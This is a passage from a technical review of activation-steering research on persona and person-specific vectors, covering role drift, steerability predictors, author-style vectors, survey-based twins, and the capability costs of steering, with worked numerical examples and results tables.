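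Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Bas and Novak used, was much harder to steer. The vector raised success by at most 7 points, and the role prompt led by about 20 points in every setting. A vector meant to make the model answer in French also failed on Llama, although the same procedure worked on Qwen. Bas and Novak's low scores for professions may therefore be partly due to their model. Yet Chen and colleagues had steered the same Llama model successfully with persona vectors, so the weak results on Llama may come from how Sampedro Mazon and colleagues built or applied their vectors. Their human check of the judge was also limited to one of the researchers, who rated 50 pairs of Qwen answers and agreed with the judge on 78%.

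Combining a prompt with a weak vector worked best. In the settings where the text stayed coherent enough, this raised success by 5 to 8 points over the prompt alone. An emulated researcher would normally have a description in its prompt anyway, so this modest gain is more relevant than how the two methods compare when used separately.

### Thirty turns

The same study tested whether vectors help a model stay in a role. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues ran 18 conversations of 30 turns under each condition and scored every reply from 0 to 3 for the role.

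| Average role score | Turns 1–5 | Turns 26–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, prompt | 2.37 | 2.19 |
| Qwen, vector | 2.42 | 2.32 |
| Qwen, prompt and vector | 2.62 | 2.21 |
| Llama, prompt | 2.44 | 2.11 |
| Llama, vector | 2.16 | 2.03 |
| Llama, prompt and vector | 2.44 | 2.24 |

On Qwen, the vector and prompt together started well ahead of the prompt alone but ended at about the same level. The vector alone seemed to decline more slowly than the prompt, but the difference could be due to chance. In the last five turns, the vector's success rate was 13 points higher than the prompt's. That gap would be useful if it held up, but the researchers chose that window after seeing the first results. On Llama, the vector alone also declined a little more slowly, but it started so low that it had less room to fall.

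This is the most direct evidence here on whether a role vector prevents persona drift, and it is discouraging. Steering was as strong at turn 30 as at turn 1, so fading steering cannot explain the decline. The growing conversation must have counteracted it, for example by giving the model more assistant-like text to continue. The experiment used constant steering on two small models. Steering only when the character weakens might work better.

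### Predicting whether a vector will work

It would save effort to know in advance whether a vector for a particular researcher will steer the model. One plausible sign is how clearly activations with and without the behaviour separate. Bas and Novak found that this separation did not predict success. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found that it did, in six models and 38 datasets covering personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

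$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

where $\mu$ is the difference between the two average activations and each trace in the denominator is the total variance within one group. The ratio had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.82 with how readily steering changed the model's choices.

The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because Bas and Novak's result concerned the size of the separation. Suppose one pair of averages is 4 units apart and each group has a variance of 16, while another pair is 2 units apart and each group has a variance of 1. The first pair is further apart, but its ratio is only $4^2/(16+16) = 0.5$. The second pair has a ratio of $2^2/(1+1) = 2$, and its groups overlap less.

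*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) supports the second measure. Across 36 datasets, steering worked better when the two groups overlapped less along the line between their averages. Bhattarai and Alhanai also made artificial activations with a known true direction. In these activations, the ratio was high mainly when the difference between the averages lay close to that direction, which would explain why the ratio predicts success.

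Bhattarai and Alhanai tested only multiple-choice questions, and a vector can change a choice between two answers without producing a convincing character in open conversation. Heavy overlap between vectors is a good reason to distrust them, but the occupational vectors on Llama were stable and clearly distinct from one another and still barely steered the model, so clear separation doesn't guarantee that a vector will work.

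### Replacing a description with a stored vector

A description in a prompt takes up space and can lose influence, so it would be convenient to store its effect as a vector and delete the text. In *As X, Do Y*, Xu (2026) tested this with prompts that combine a persona X and a task Y, such as a lawyer reviewing a business plan. Xu compared the activations at one layer and token under four prompts.

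| | Baseline task | Task Y |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline persona | $h_{BB}$ | $h_{BY}$ |
| Persona X | $h_{XB}$ | $h_{XY}$ |

The baseline persona is "a thoughtful person", and the baseline task is to advise someone facing a difficult decision. The separate effects of the persona and the task are

$$\Delta_X = h_{XB} - h_{BB}, \qquad \Delta_Y = h_{BY} - h_{BB}$$

If the two effects add, then $h_{XY}$ should be close to $h_{BB} + \Delta_X + \Delta_Y$. Any difference is an interaction between persona and task. Suppose the baseline activation is $(1, 1)$, the persona alone gives $(3, 1)$ and the task alone gives $(1, 4)$. The effects are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, so the predicted activation with both is $(3, 4)$. If the true activation is $(3.2, 4.1)$, the interaction is $(0.2, 0.1)$.

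Xu replaced the true activation with the prediction and measured how much the probabilities of the next ten tokens changed. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p \parallel q) = \sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are two sets of probabilities for the possible next tokens $w$. It is 0 when they are identical. If one set gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.37. Xu uses 0.1 as a rough limit for a change so small that the output is nearly unaffected.

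The prediction worked well around the start of the answer. For Gemma 2 2B and short personas such as Warren Buffett and Karl Marx, the median divergence at the last prompt token was 0.0004 at layer 6, 0.033 at layer 10 and 0.371 at layer 14. At layer 14, it was only 0.049 for the first generated token and 0.060 for the second. The pattern was similar in two small Qwen models and in a larger set of tasks with detailed descriptions of eight professions.

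In all these tests, the persona's description was still in the prompt. After an activation was replaced at an early layer, later layers could still recover information about the persona by attending to that description. The low divergence therefore shows that persona and task combine simply at that point, but not that the replaced activation contains the whole persona.

Xu then replaced the description of a profession in the prompt with "a thoughtful person" and inserted the stored prediction at the last prompt token. The target was what the model would have written with the full description.

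| Change to the prompt without the description | Median divergence from the target |
|---|---|
| None | 3.05 |
| Stored prediction at layer 14 | 2.84 |
| True activation at layer 14 | 2.64 |
| Stored prediction at layers 10, 12 and 14 | 2.81 |
| Stored prediction at nine layers from 6 to 22 | 3.01 |

The stored prediction closed only 7% of the gap. Even the true activation closed only 13%, so a better estimate would not have solved the problem. Changing more layers hardly helped, and changing many of them removed most of the small gain.

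Xu's explanation is that later tokens keep attending to the persona text. An activation at one token can shape the next few words, but each new token can also draw directly on every part of the description. Another test supports this explanation. With the description in place, 16 of 24 answers contained vocabulary typical of the profession, such as "single point of failure" for an engineer. When Xu subtracted the persona's effect from the last prompt token, 15 still did. When Xu deleted the description and changed no activations, only one did.

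*Knowledge Packs* (Pustovit, 2026) shows that a complete replacement for a description in the prompt would have to contain the "key" and "value" that every layer of the model stores for each token of the description. The keys determine how much later tokens attend to each earlier token, and the values supply the information they take from it. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the description's keys and values do not depend on the conversation that follows. In 700 comparisons on factual questions, two models of about 8 billion parameters gave the same output from a text's stored keys and values as from the text itself.

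Llama 3.1 8B stores 65,536 numbers for each token's keys and values, so a 300-token description takes about 20 million numbers, while a steering vector for one layer has 4,096. Loading the stored keys and values saves the model from processing the description again, but it should not make the character more stable, because the model produces the same output as it would from the text.

Pustovit also added a style vector to the stored values to make the models write more careful code. This produced about 43% of the improvement that examples in the prompt did. A vector for formal style could work alongside stored facts if it was weak enough. Accuracy on factual questions stayed at about 72% up to a strength of 0.7, but fell to 40.5% at a strength of 2. This suggests using text, or its stored keys and values, to supply an emulated researcher's facts and a weak vector to adjust the researcher's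 manner.

Xu's experiment doesn't rule out ordinary steering, because it changed activations at only one token, while ordinary steering changes them at every token of the reply. The models also had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and the tests covered only single answers in English. Even so, an operator should keep the persona's description in the context and restore it when an agent restarts from its notes. Without the description, the persona can fail, as Paul's did when the model received his description only on the first turn.

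### What the model represents as true

Even when a prompt makes a model give a convincing impression of a scientist, the model may still treat the scientist's claims as lines in a role and rely on its own view of the facts. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, by Sturgeon, Africa and Black, tested this with 15 historical personas, including Turing, Curie and Charles Darwin. Darwin, for example, would have accepted the false claim that an "aether" carries light but rejected the false claim that the Sun orbits the Earth.

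The researchers trained a probe on plain true and false statements to find a direction in the activations that separates them. They then compared false statements that the persona believed with false statements on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. If a persona changes what the model represents as true, the first group should move toward the true side.

In Llama 3.3 70B, a persona prompt lowered the probe's scores for every kind of statement, including true ones. At one layer, scores fell less for falsehoods the persona believed (by 0.91) than for those it would have rejected (by 1.88). The two groups' scores still stayed close together, and the probe did not score the persona's false beliefs as true. The model identified as the persona every time, but its answers scored only 59 out of 100 for matching the persona's worldview.

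Fine-tuning on the persona's conversations raised that worldview score to 87, but it hardly changed what the model represented as true. The fine-tuned Llama usually retracted the persona's false beliefs when challenged, and it reasoned consistently from them in only 34.5% of cases. This inconsistency is a problem for emulated research, which depends on following a person's assumptions to their consequences. A model might state a researcher's unusual premise and then plan the next experiment as if the premise were false.

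Some of the retractions may have been good role-play. When a user told the fine-tuned "Darwin" that many experts disagreed about the aether, he replied, as a careful naturalist might, that he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. The probe results are separate evidence. The models were more likely to defend a statement if the probe placed it closer to the true side, although the relationship was weak.

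A longer procedure designed to train a character had a deeper effect. On Llama, it shifted the persona's false beliefs toward true by 0.12 to 0.20 more than the comparison statements, on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true). It also made the model deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before. The effect was less clear on Qwen 3 8B. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probe may partly track how plausible a statement sounds.

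Lampinen and colleagues, who showed a truth direction reversing in chatbots that talk about chakras, found larger changes from conversation. When two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious, the representation of the relevant claims switched back and forth as the model took each side. The changes were much weaker after the model had only written a story on a similar subject. They were stronger in the 27B version of Gemma 3 than in the 12B version, and the 4B version showed little change.

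Sturgeon and colleagues mostly tested separate statements after a short description or some training, while Lampinen and colleagues looked at claims that the character had already been making in the conversation. A description alone may therefore leave the model's own assessment of the evidence mostly unchanged, while defending one position through a long session may change how the model represents that position. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the shifts as role-play rather than a change in belief because the shifts reverse easily.

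Neither study tested whether steering toward a persona changes what the model represents as true. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the direction separating falsehoods the persona believed from those it rejected was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. Steering along the first direction might therefore make a model assert more of a scientist's beliefs without treating them as true, although later layers could still link the two. An experimenter could check this by giving a steered "Darwin" a problem that doesn't mention the aether but whose answer depends on whether it exists, and seeing whether the solution assumes it does.

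## Vectors made from one person's own writing

A language model's training data contains a great deal about Marie Curie and Charles Darwin, but perhaps almost nothing about a particular living researcher. A vector for someone less famous has to come from that person's own papers, emails or posts. Most methods for building such vectors aim to reproduce how the person writes. A few use survey answers or recorded speech to predict what the person would decide.

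### One direction per aspect of style

*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, 2026) presents A3S, a method for rewriting a text in a given author's style while keeping its meaning. For each aspect of style, the model rewrites a sample of the author's writing four times with that aspect reversed, for example by making a funny passage serious or changing first person to third. As with a persona vector, subtracting the average activation of the rewrites from that of the sample gives a direction $s_d$ for each aspect $d$. Tran and colleagues tried seven aspects and kept four: tone, perspective, structure and figurative language. Each author therefore needs 16 rewrites, which take about half a minute.

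The directions for different aspects had a lot in common. Averaged over 15 authors, every pair had a clearly positive cosine similarity. Tran and colleagues call this common part a shared authorship component. After they subtracted it, 60% of the pairs pointed in opposing directions, with perspective and structure on one side and syntax and vocabulary on the other. The remainders averaged 63% of the length of the original directions, so they are not minor.

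A plain average keeps the shared component but lets the remainders cancel. Suppose the direction for tone is $(3, 2)$ and the one for structure is $(3, -1)$. The first number is the shared component, and the average is $(3, 0.5)$. A3S instead computes

$$s = \sum_d (R_d + A_d) \odot s_d$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors number by number. $R_d$ gives more weight to a number that is large compared with the same number in the other aspects, and $A_d$ is the cosine similarity between the aspect and the others combined. In the example, this gives $(6.7, 1.6)$, or about $(3, 0.7)$ after rescaling, so more of the disagreement survives.

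The directions must have something in common because they all start from the same sample. Part of what they share may just be the difference between human writing and a model's rewriting, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the shared component may partly reflect the model that wrote the variants. Some of the conflict also follows from the calculation. If the shared component is close to the average of the directions, subtracting it leaves remainders that nearly add up to zero, so they must oppose one another to some extent.

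Steering with the parts separately gives better evidence. A model trained to ignore topic scored outputs by the cosine similarity between their style and the author's. The shared component alone scored 0.27. Adding the remainders raised this to 0.34, and reversing them lowered it to 0.15, so the remainders carry information about the author. At the same steering strength, the plain average of the original directions scored 0.32 and the A3S merge scored 0.38.

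The aspect labels are less reliable. GPT-4.1 classified each rewrite by the aspect it had changed most. The result matched the intended aspect for 94% of the tone rewrites but only 26% of the structure rewrites, because reorganising a text usually changes its wording and tone as well. When A3S set the steering strength for each text, figurative language alone scored 0.46, better than the plain average of all four aspects (0.44) and almost as good as the merge (0.49). Merging all seven aspects scored only 0.39.

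### Style scores and copied wording

Tran and colleagues tested A3S on 3,600 pairings of a Reddit text with another author's style, 1,496 tweets and 100 longer pieces of writing. They compared it with four ways of prompting, two earlier steering methods and TinyStyler, a model trained to imitate authors. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, except for TinyStyler, which uses its own model. The first number in each cell measures resemblance to the target author's style, where 0.5 corresponds to a cosine similarity of zero, and the second measures how much of the original meaning survived.

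| Style / meaning | Reddit | Tweets | Longer writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt with the sample | 0.770 / 0.607 | 0.814 / 0.660 | 0.767 / 0.649 |
| Prompt with a list of style descriptors | 0.651 / 0.699 | 0.693 / 0.738 | 0.640 / 0.842 |
| Prompt with an analysis of register | 0.653 / 0.796 | 0.712 / 0.795 | 0.649 / 0.926 |
| Prompt with the aspects used in A3S | 0.653 / 0.662 | 0.741 / 0.708 | 0.652 / 0.916 |
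| Steering against other authors' styles | 0.651 / 0.729 | 0.727 / 0.714 | 0.665 / 0.813 |
| Steering with one direction per author | 0.660 / 0.770 | 0.740 / 0.707 | 0.658 / 0.836 |
| TinyStyler | 0.648 / 0.735 | 0.727 / 0.746 | 0.628 / 0.703 |
| A3S | 0.665 / 0.821 | 0.742 / 0.748 | 0.674 / 0.863 |

The simple prompt has by far the best style scores because its output copies the author's sample. The style score compares the output with that same sample, so repeating it raises the score. On Reddit, the output was on average 14 times as long as the text it was supposed to rewrite and shared long runs of words with the sample. Its overlap with the sample was 0.41 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 for A3S. A fairer test of every method in the table would compare the output with texts by the author that the method had not used.

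Without the simple prompt, A3S has the best style score on all three benchmarks, but its lead over a single direction per author is only 0.005 on Reddit and 0.002 on tweets. With Llama 3.2 3B, splitting the style into aspects helped more on another style measure, raising it from 0.57 to 0.76 on tweets, but the meaning score fell from 0.70 to 0.55. One Llama output turned "practically untouchable" into "PRACtically UNTACHOOL", which exaggerates a casual Reddit user's style instead of imitating it.

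In a human preference test, people read a sample of an author's writing and chose between rewrites by A3S and TinyStyler. The test used 70 items from Reddit, with three judgments each. People preferred A3S 114 times and TinyStyler 71 times, with 25 ties. Excluding ties, A3S won 61.6% of the judgments (95% interval 53% to 70%), which is a good result against a model trained on Reddit data. The test didn't include single-direction steering, so it doesn't show that people can see the benefit of separate aspects.

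### Stable habits and particular situations

One person may write terse emails and long, playful forum posts. GLASS, a method introduced in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), therefore uses two vectors at once. One is a global vector, which represents habits that appear in everything the person writes. To build it, GLASS passes the activations from the person's past texts through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses each activation as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. GLASS then averages these features and converts the result back into an ordinary vector. If style and topic fall into different features, averaging over many topics should leave mainly style.

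To make the local vectors, GLASS groups the person's past requests by their wording. For each group, it compares activations when the prompt contains the person's own examples with activations when it contains other people's. For a new request, GLASS finds the closest group and adds both vectors at different layers.

The tests used Llama 3 8B and 200 users. The table gives ROUGE-L overlap with what the person really wrote.

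| | News headlines | Titles of scholarly papers |
|---|---|---|
| No personal data | 0.131 | 0.388 |
| Local vectors only | 0.138 | 0.390 |
| Global vector only | 0.155 | 0.410 |
| Both | 0.164 | 0.430 |

The global vector alone gave 73% of the full improvement on headlines and 52% on titles. The local vectors did little by themselves but added a useful amount on top of it. Some of the global vector's benefit may have nothing to do with the person, because GLASS does not subtract anyone else's average from it. Adding the average activation of many headlines could make the output more like a headline in general. GPT-5 also rated how personal the outputs were on a scale from 1 to 5. GLASS scored higher than every rival but averaged only 2.0 to 2.2 on its four tasks, which is far from a convincing imitation.

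Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, try to remove the impersonal parts of a person's texts before making the vector. For each token in a past text, they compare its probability when the model has the person's other texts with its probability when it doesn't:

$$\Delta_t = \log p(\text{token} \mid \text{other texts}) - \log p(\text{token} \mid \text{no other texts})$$

Suppose a reviewer likes to call films a "gem". If the reviewer's other reviews raise that word's probability from 0.02 to 0.08, then $\Delta_t = \log 4 \approx 1.39$, which is above the threshold of 1.0 that the study used for reviews. The probability of "the" might rise only from 0.28 to 0.30, which gives $\Delta_t \approx 0.07$. SteerX keeps the tokens above the threshold, has a language model turn them into a short description of the person's style and uses that description when computing the steering vector. The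 threshold removes generic words, but it would also keep words for subjects the person often writes about, such as "dog" for someone who reviews only films about dogs.

SteerX gave mixed results for activation steering. Zhao and colleagues tested it on the 100 most active users in a set of Amazon film reviews and another of Reddit posts. Qwen3-8B's METEOR score, another measure of word overlap, was 0.191 when writing reviews with no personal data, 0.209 with two of the user's past reviews in the prompt, 0.210 with an ordinary style vector added and 0.214 with SteerX. With the 14B model, SteerX lowered the style vector's score from 0.220 to 0.219. The larger gains came from applying SteerX to a method that adjusts the model's final word scores instead of its activations.

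FleetPilot (Du, Liu and colleagues, *Fleet Pilot*, 2026) makes a new vector for every request. For each of the user's past texts, it runs the same request and answer through the model twice, once with related texts by the user in the prompt and once with other people's texts. Because the answer is identical both times, the difference in activations comes from the surrounding text. FleetPilot stores these differences and, for a new request, averages the ones from the most similar past requests. It also puts relevant past texts in the prompt.

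| | News headlines (ROUGE-L) | Abstracts (ROUGE-L) | Choosing web functions (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personal data | 0.130 | 0.202 | 60.2% |
| Best result with examples in the prompt | 0.152 | 0.215 | 84.2% |
| Examples plus the best rival steering method | 0.154 | 0.229 | 85.0% |
| FleetPilot | 0.167 | 0.231 | 85.7% |

Examples in the prompt accounted for 94% of the improvement on the web task, where the model has to act on the user's preferences. They accounted for 59% on headlines and 46% on abstracts, so steering contributed most on the tasks where phrasing mattered most. Du and colleagues argue that a fixed user vector cannot work well because preferences depend on the request and change over time. Their results support this for headlines, but FleetPilot was only 0.002 ahead of a fixed vector on abstracts.

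### The limits of one fixed direction

A single direction shifts every text in the same way. If a researcher's vector is $(2, 3)$ for informal notes and $(2, -3)$ for papers, the average is $(2, 0)$, which keeps what the two have in common but fits neither. Local vectors avoid this by changing the direction with the situation. The GLASS results suggest that a fixed direction can still capture much of a person's general style.

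Keeping the person's texts in the prompt, as FleetPilot does, supplies facts that a vector probably can't. An emulated researcher might therefore need those texts, one stable vector, and a few others for different kinds of work. Switching between vectors might make the character less consistent. All four methods were tested on single outputs, so it is unknown how the combination would behave over a long session.

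These benchmarks also test very little of the person's judgement. A3S has to preserve the meaning of the source text, so even a perfect score would only show that it can express somebody else's conclusions in the researcher's voice. In one SteerX example, the prompt included the user's five-star rating and the title of the review, which called the film great, so the model only had to explain a verdict it had been given. A model writing a headline likewise starts from a finished article. A method could do well on all these tasks and still be unable to predict whether a researcher would accept a new argument.

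### Predicting how much people liked each other

Two studies from late 2026 test person-specific vectors on judgements absent from the data used to make them. In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) used recordings of video calls between strangers, who afterwards rated how much they liked each other on a scale of 1 to 7. The researchers built "twins" of 710 of these people from their other calls. Each twin was a 27B Qwen model prompted with the person's age, education, personality scores and three excerpts of their speech. Twins of people who had met then held simulated conversations and rated each other, and the researchers compared the average rating for each of the 355 pairs with the real one.

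Some twins also had a steering vector trained on the person's speech and personality scores. Others had a small add-on fine-tuned on everyone's speech, and some had both. Ye and colleagues chose the main comparison for the first round in advance. They then corrected several technical problems and ran an exploratory second round with longer conversations.

| Correlation with real liking | First round | Second round |
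|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.231 | 0.277 |
| Prompt and fine-tuning | 0.206 | 0.129 |
| Prompt and personal vector | 0.133 | 0.004 |
| All three | 0.154 | 0.094 |

In the planned comparison, twins with both additions scored 0.077 lower than twins with only a prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second round, the personal vector reduced the correlation by 0.273, to almost zero, a drop too large to be due to chance. For comparison, a simple statistical model using questionnaires and each person's past ratings reached 0.330.

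Much of the damage came from worse conversations. With the vector, a speaker repeated a whole sentence in 38% of calls, compared with 6% for the prompt alone and none of the real calls. The typical turn grew to 18 words, compared with four for real people. A milder vector might have done less harm, so the result is strong evidence against these vectors but weaker evidence against making vectors from one person's writing in general.

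Ye and colleagues also tested whether the vectors captured the person at all, by measuring how well the model predicted speech kept out of training. The model predicted a person's speech better with that person's vector than with someone else's, but no better than with no vector. Comparing only the two vectors would have made the method look successful. A no-vector comparison would be useful for any emulated researcher, since a vector can be distinctive without making the model more like the person.

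Even without steering, the twins reproduced little of their owners' judgement. They identified which of two people had liked the other more in only 53% to 54% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) similarly found that twins made with prompts captured individual thinking only minimally better than empty personas. In the study of video calls, predictions improved when a small statistical model, trained on other real calls, combined the twin's answers with the person's past ratings. This raised the correlation by 0.059 over the model that used questionnaires and past ratings, though the interval (0.001 to 0.115) only just excludes zero.

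### Predicting survey answers

Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) had more success in *VISTA* by making vectors from people's survey answers instead of their prose. One network compresses a person's answers into 32 numbers, and a second turns those numbers into a steering vector for Llama 3 8B. Training adjusts the second network until the steered model picks the answers people actually gave. The answers came from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, politics and science. The researchers trained on 3,956 people in the United States and Britain and tested on 848 others, using about 130 of each person's answers to predict the rest.

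The steered model was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than the same model with all 130 answers in its prompt, though the two were about equally accurate on questions that divided the population. In tuning runs, the best setting was 5.1 points more accurate with a person's own vector than with another respondent's. This is the clearest evidence so far that a person-specific vector can predict judgements that the person has made but that were not given to the model.

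VISTA's training data included thousands of other people's answers to the questions withheld for each person. VISTA can therefore learn, for example, that people who often attend church tend to answer a question about abortion in a certain way. It can't learn such patterns this way for a research problem that has only just come up, because nobody can collect thousands of answers to it.

VISTA also seems to place people on a few broad dimensions more than it captures them as individuals. Its main steering direction on this survey ran from secular to religious and traditional views. Eight well-chosen questions gave 94% of the full questionnaire's improvement. As with Big Five profiles, two researchers who disagree about a problem could have almost identical vectors.

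In a harder test, the system had to predict the opinions of 858 other Americans on medicine, science and risk from their 18 answers about abstract beliefs, such as whether the world is a safe place. Before any steering, a person's own profile predicted 63.2% of the answers correctly, compared with 61.5% for the average profile. The steered model was about as accurate as one with the 18 answers in its prompt. Steering improved accuracy overall but lowered it by 3.7 points where the person held the majority view. Xu and colleagues caution that survey answers are not behaviour and that predicting choices in concrete dilemmas remains untested.

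An earlier study, *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yang and Zhang, 2024), found steering directions from each person's answers to a 120-item personality questionnaire and tested them on a 300-item version. This test was less clean because the longer version contains the shorter one, so up to 40% of the test questions could be ones whose answers the method had already used.

In one of the two 2026 studies, vectors trained on speech made predictions of liking worse, while in the other, vectors trained on answers improved predictions of other answers. The tasks and models differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the results suggest that a researcher's past decisions would be better training material than the researcher's prose. Referee reports, forecasts and comments on proposals all record such decisions.

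No published study appears to have used a person-specific vector to predict a researcher's judgements on new research problems. One could test this by making a vector from a referee's earlier reports and having the steered model assess papers the referee reviewed later. The test would need three comparisons: the same prompt without a vector, the same prompt with the vector of another referee in the field, and a model given only how often this referee recommends acceptance.

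## What steering costs in capability, coherence and safety

A vector that captured a researcher's judgement would not be worth using if it made the model worse at research. Constant steering makes models repeat themselves over a few turns, and one rule for steering selectively lowered Llama's score on an exam by 16 points. Several studies from 2026 measured such effects, but their estimates differ widely, mostly because their steering strengths and tests differ.

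### How a steering vector does damage

A persona vector can contain components unrelated to the trait, and steering passes these on to every later layer. Stronger steering scales them up along with the trait. Suppose the first number of an activation carries the trait, the second matters for arithmetic, and the persona vector is $(2, 0.5)$. A coefficient of 1 shifts the second number by 0.5, which may do no harm, but a coefficient of 6 shifts it by 3.

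Even a steering vector that changes only the intended trait can weaken other information, because most current models rescale an activation to a standard length before a layer receives it. For example, the activation $(3, 4)$, where only the second number carries the trait, has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 gives $(0.6, 0.8)$. If steering adds 9 to the trait, the activation becomes $(3, 13)$, which rescales to about $(0.22, 0.97)$. The first number is still 3 in the residual stream, but the next layer receives it at little more than a third of its former size.

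Strong steering can also produce activations that ordinary text never would. The later layers were trained only on activations from real text, so their response to other activations is untrained. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, cite earlier work showing that steering can push activations outside the range that natural prompts reach. In their experiments, they used unit-length vectors to make four models reason more briefly or at greater length. The next table gives the strongest steering at which nearly all answers still ended normally. The last column shows that strength divided by the typical length of an activation at that layer.

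| Model | Typical activation length | Strongest usable coefficient | Share of typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267 | 40 | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.4 | 4 | 38% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 403 | 200 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 6 to 8 | 64% to 85% |

The usable steering coefficients differ fiftyfold between Mistral and Gemma. The limits differ less than sixfold across the four models when measured relative to the size of a typical activation, but each model still needs its own test.

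### Steering three attention heads

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the damage from steering by finding where in the model a persona arises. Each layer has an attention part, made up of heads that work in parallel, followed by a feed-forward part that processes each token separately. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads in each of its 28 layers, or 784 in all.

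The researchers used Chen and colleagues' procedure to make persona vectors for six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and defeatism. They computed the vectors from the residual stream and from the output of every attention and feed-forward module. In the residual stream, each trait's direction changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply after one attention module, and then stayed nearly the same through the final layer. That module was at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers steered the output of each module in turn, only steering at these attention modules raised the trait scores substantially. The exception was hallucination in Qwen, which responded at layer 19.

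They then scored every head in the layer by how much it contributed to the trait:

$$s_i = \Big\langle c_i,\ \sum_j c_j \Big\rangle$$

Here $c_i$ is what head $i$ adds to the persona vector at the output of the attention part. Suppose three heads contribute $(2, 3)$, $(1, 1.5)$ and $(0, -0.5)$, which sum to $(3, 4)$. Their scores are 18, 9 and $-2$, so the first head contributes most and the third works slightly against the trait. In each model, the same three heads were among the top contributors for all six traits.

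To test whether the heads matter, the researchers prompted Qwen to show a trait and set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero. Trait scores fell sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores hardly changed. Zeroing random heads had no such effect. The experiment went through the top heads of three layers in turn, so a persona probably depends on more than three heads.

The researchers mainly compared places to steer. For each, they tried many steering strengths and calculated the average trait score they could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or more out of 100.

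| Where the vector goes in | Humour, Qwen | Defeatism, Llama | Hallucination, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, end of layer | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 |
| Residual stream, after attention | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 |
| The three heads | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 |
| The three heads and the opposing heads | 41.1 | 43.3 | 25.9 |

The three heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama, counting both adding and removing each trait. The three exceptions on Llama were attempts to add evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The benefit ranged from more than triple the usual score for humour on Qwen to a modest gain for defeatism on Llama.

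Izawa and colleagues suspect that steering the residual stream amplifies noise because so much unrelated information meets there. More likely, steering three heads instead helps because it uses a cleaner direction. In these two models, a layer multiplies each head's output by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the residual stream, so adding a fixed vector to three heads is exactly the same as adding some other fixed vector to the residual stream just after attention. That other vector contains only what those heads contribute to the trait, not whatever the other heads and earlier layers picked up. Xenos and colleagues also benefited from a cleaner direction when they removed the parts of a vector that vary among other concepts. If this explanation is right, an operator could get the same benefit with ordinary steering tools.

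The heads mainly change style and have little effect on factual content, so steering them is more likely to help an emulation match a researcher's style than their reasoning. Izawa and colleagues found such heads in several layers of two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B, so finding them in a bigger model may require searching more layers.

### A frontier between behaviour and capability

Stronger steering usually produces more of a trait and does more damage, so a vector's effects need to be measured at several strengths. A frontier shows the largest change in behaviour available for each amount of damage. Suppose four strengths raise a trait by 4, 9, 13 and 15 points and lower an exam score by 0.5, 2, 4 and 9 points. An operator who accepts a loss of 1 point on the exam can raise the trait by 4 points, and one who accepts a loss of 5 can raise it by 13. Raising the trait from 13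 to 15 points would lower the exam score by another 5 points.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, worked out frontiers for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and a preference for immediate rewards, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj first chose the layer where steering changed the behaviour most, then the strength $\alpha$ with the largest effect that satisfied

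$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \geq -\varepsilon$$

where $L_k(\alpha)$ is a cautious estimate of the change in accuracy on exam $k$ (the lower end of a 95% interval) and $\varepsilon$ is the accepted loss. The exams were MMLU, a set of science questions called ARC-Challenge, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. Raj then fixed the settings and tested them on new questions.

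Seven behaviours, two directions and four models make 56 cases.

| Accepted loss | Cases where some steering was allowed | Effective and within the limit on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

The effects on behaviour held up almost perfectly on new questions. Most of the failures occurred because exam scores changed by more than the limit allowed. Where the limit was 1 point, some of these failures may be noise, because 1,500 questions are too few to measure such a small change reliably.

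Raj then tested the settings chosen for the 3-point limit on GSM8K word problems. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points, more than three times the limit. The test used only 64 problems, so each one changes accuracy by 1.6 points, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. The average is stronger evidence than any single case, although all the cases use the same problems. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, and this decline tended to be larger when steering was stronger relative to the activations (rank correlation 0.82).

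### Why exam scores miss the damage

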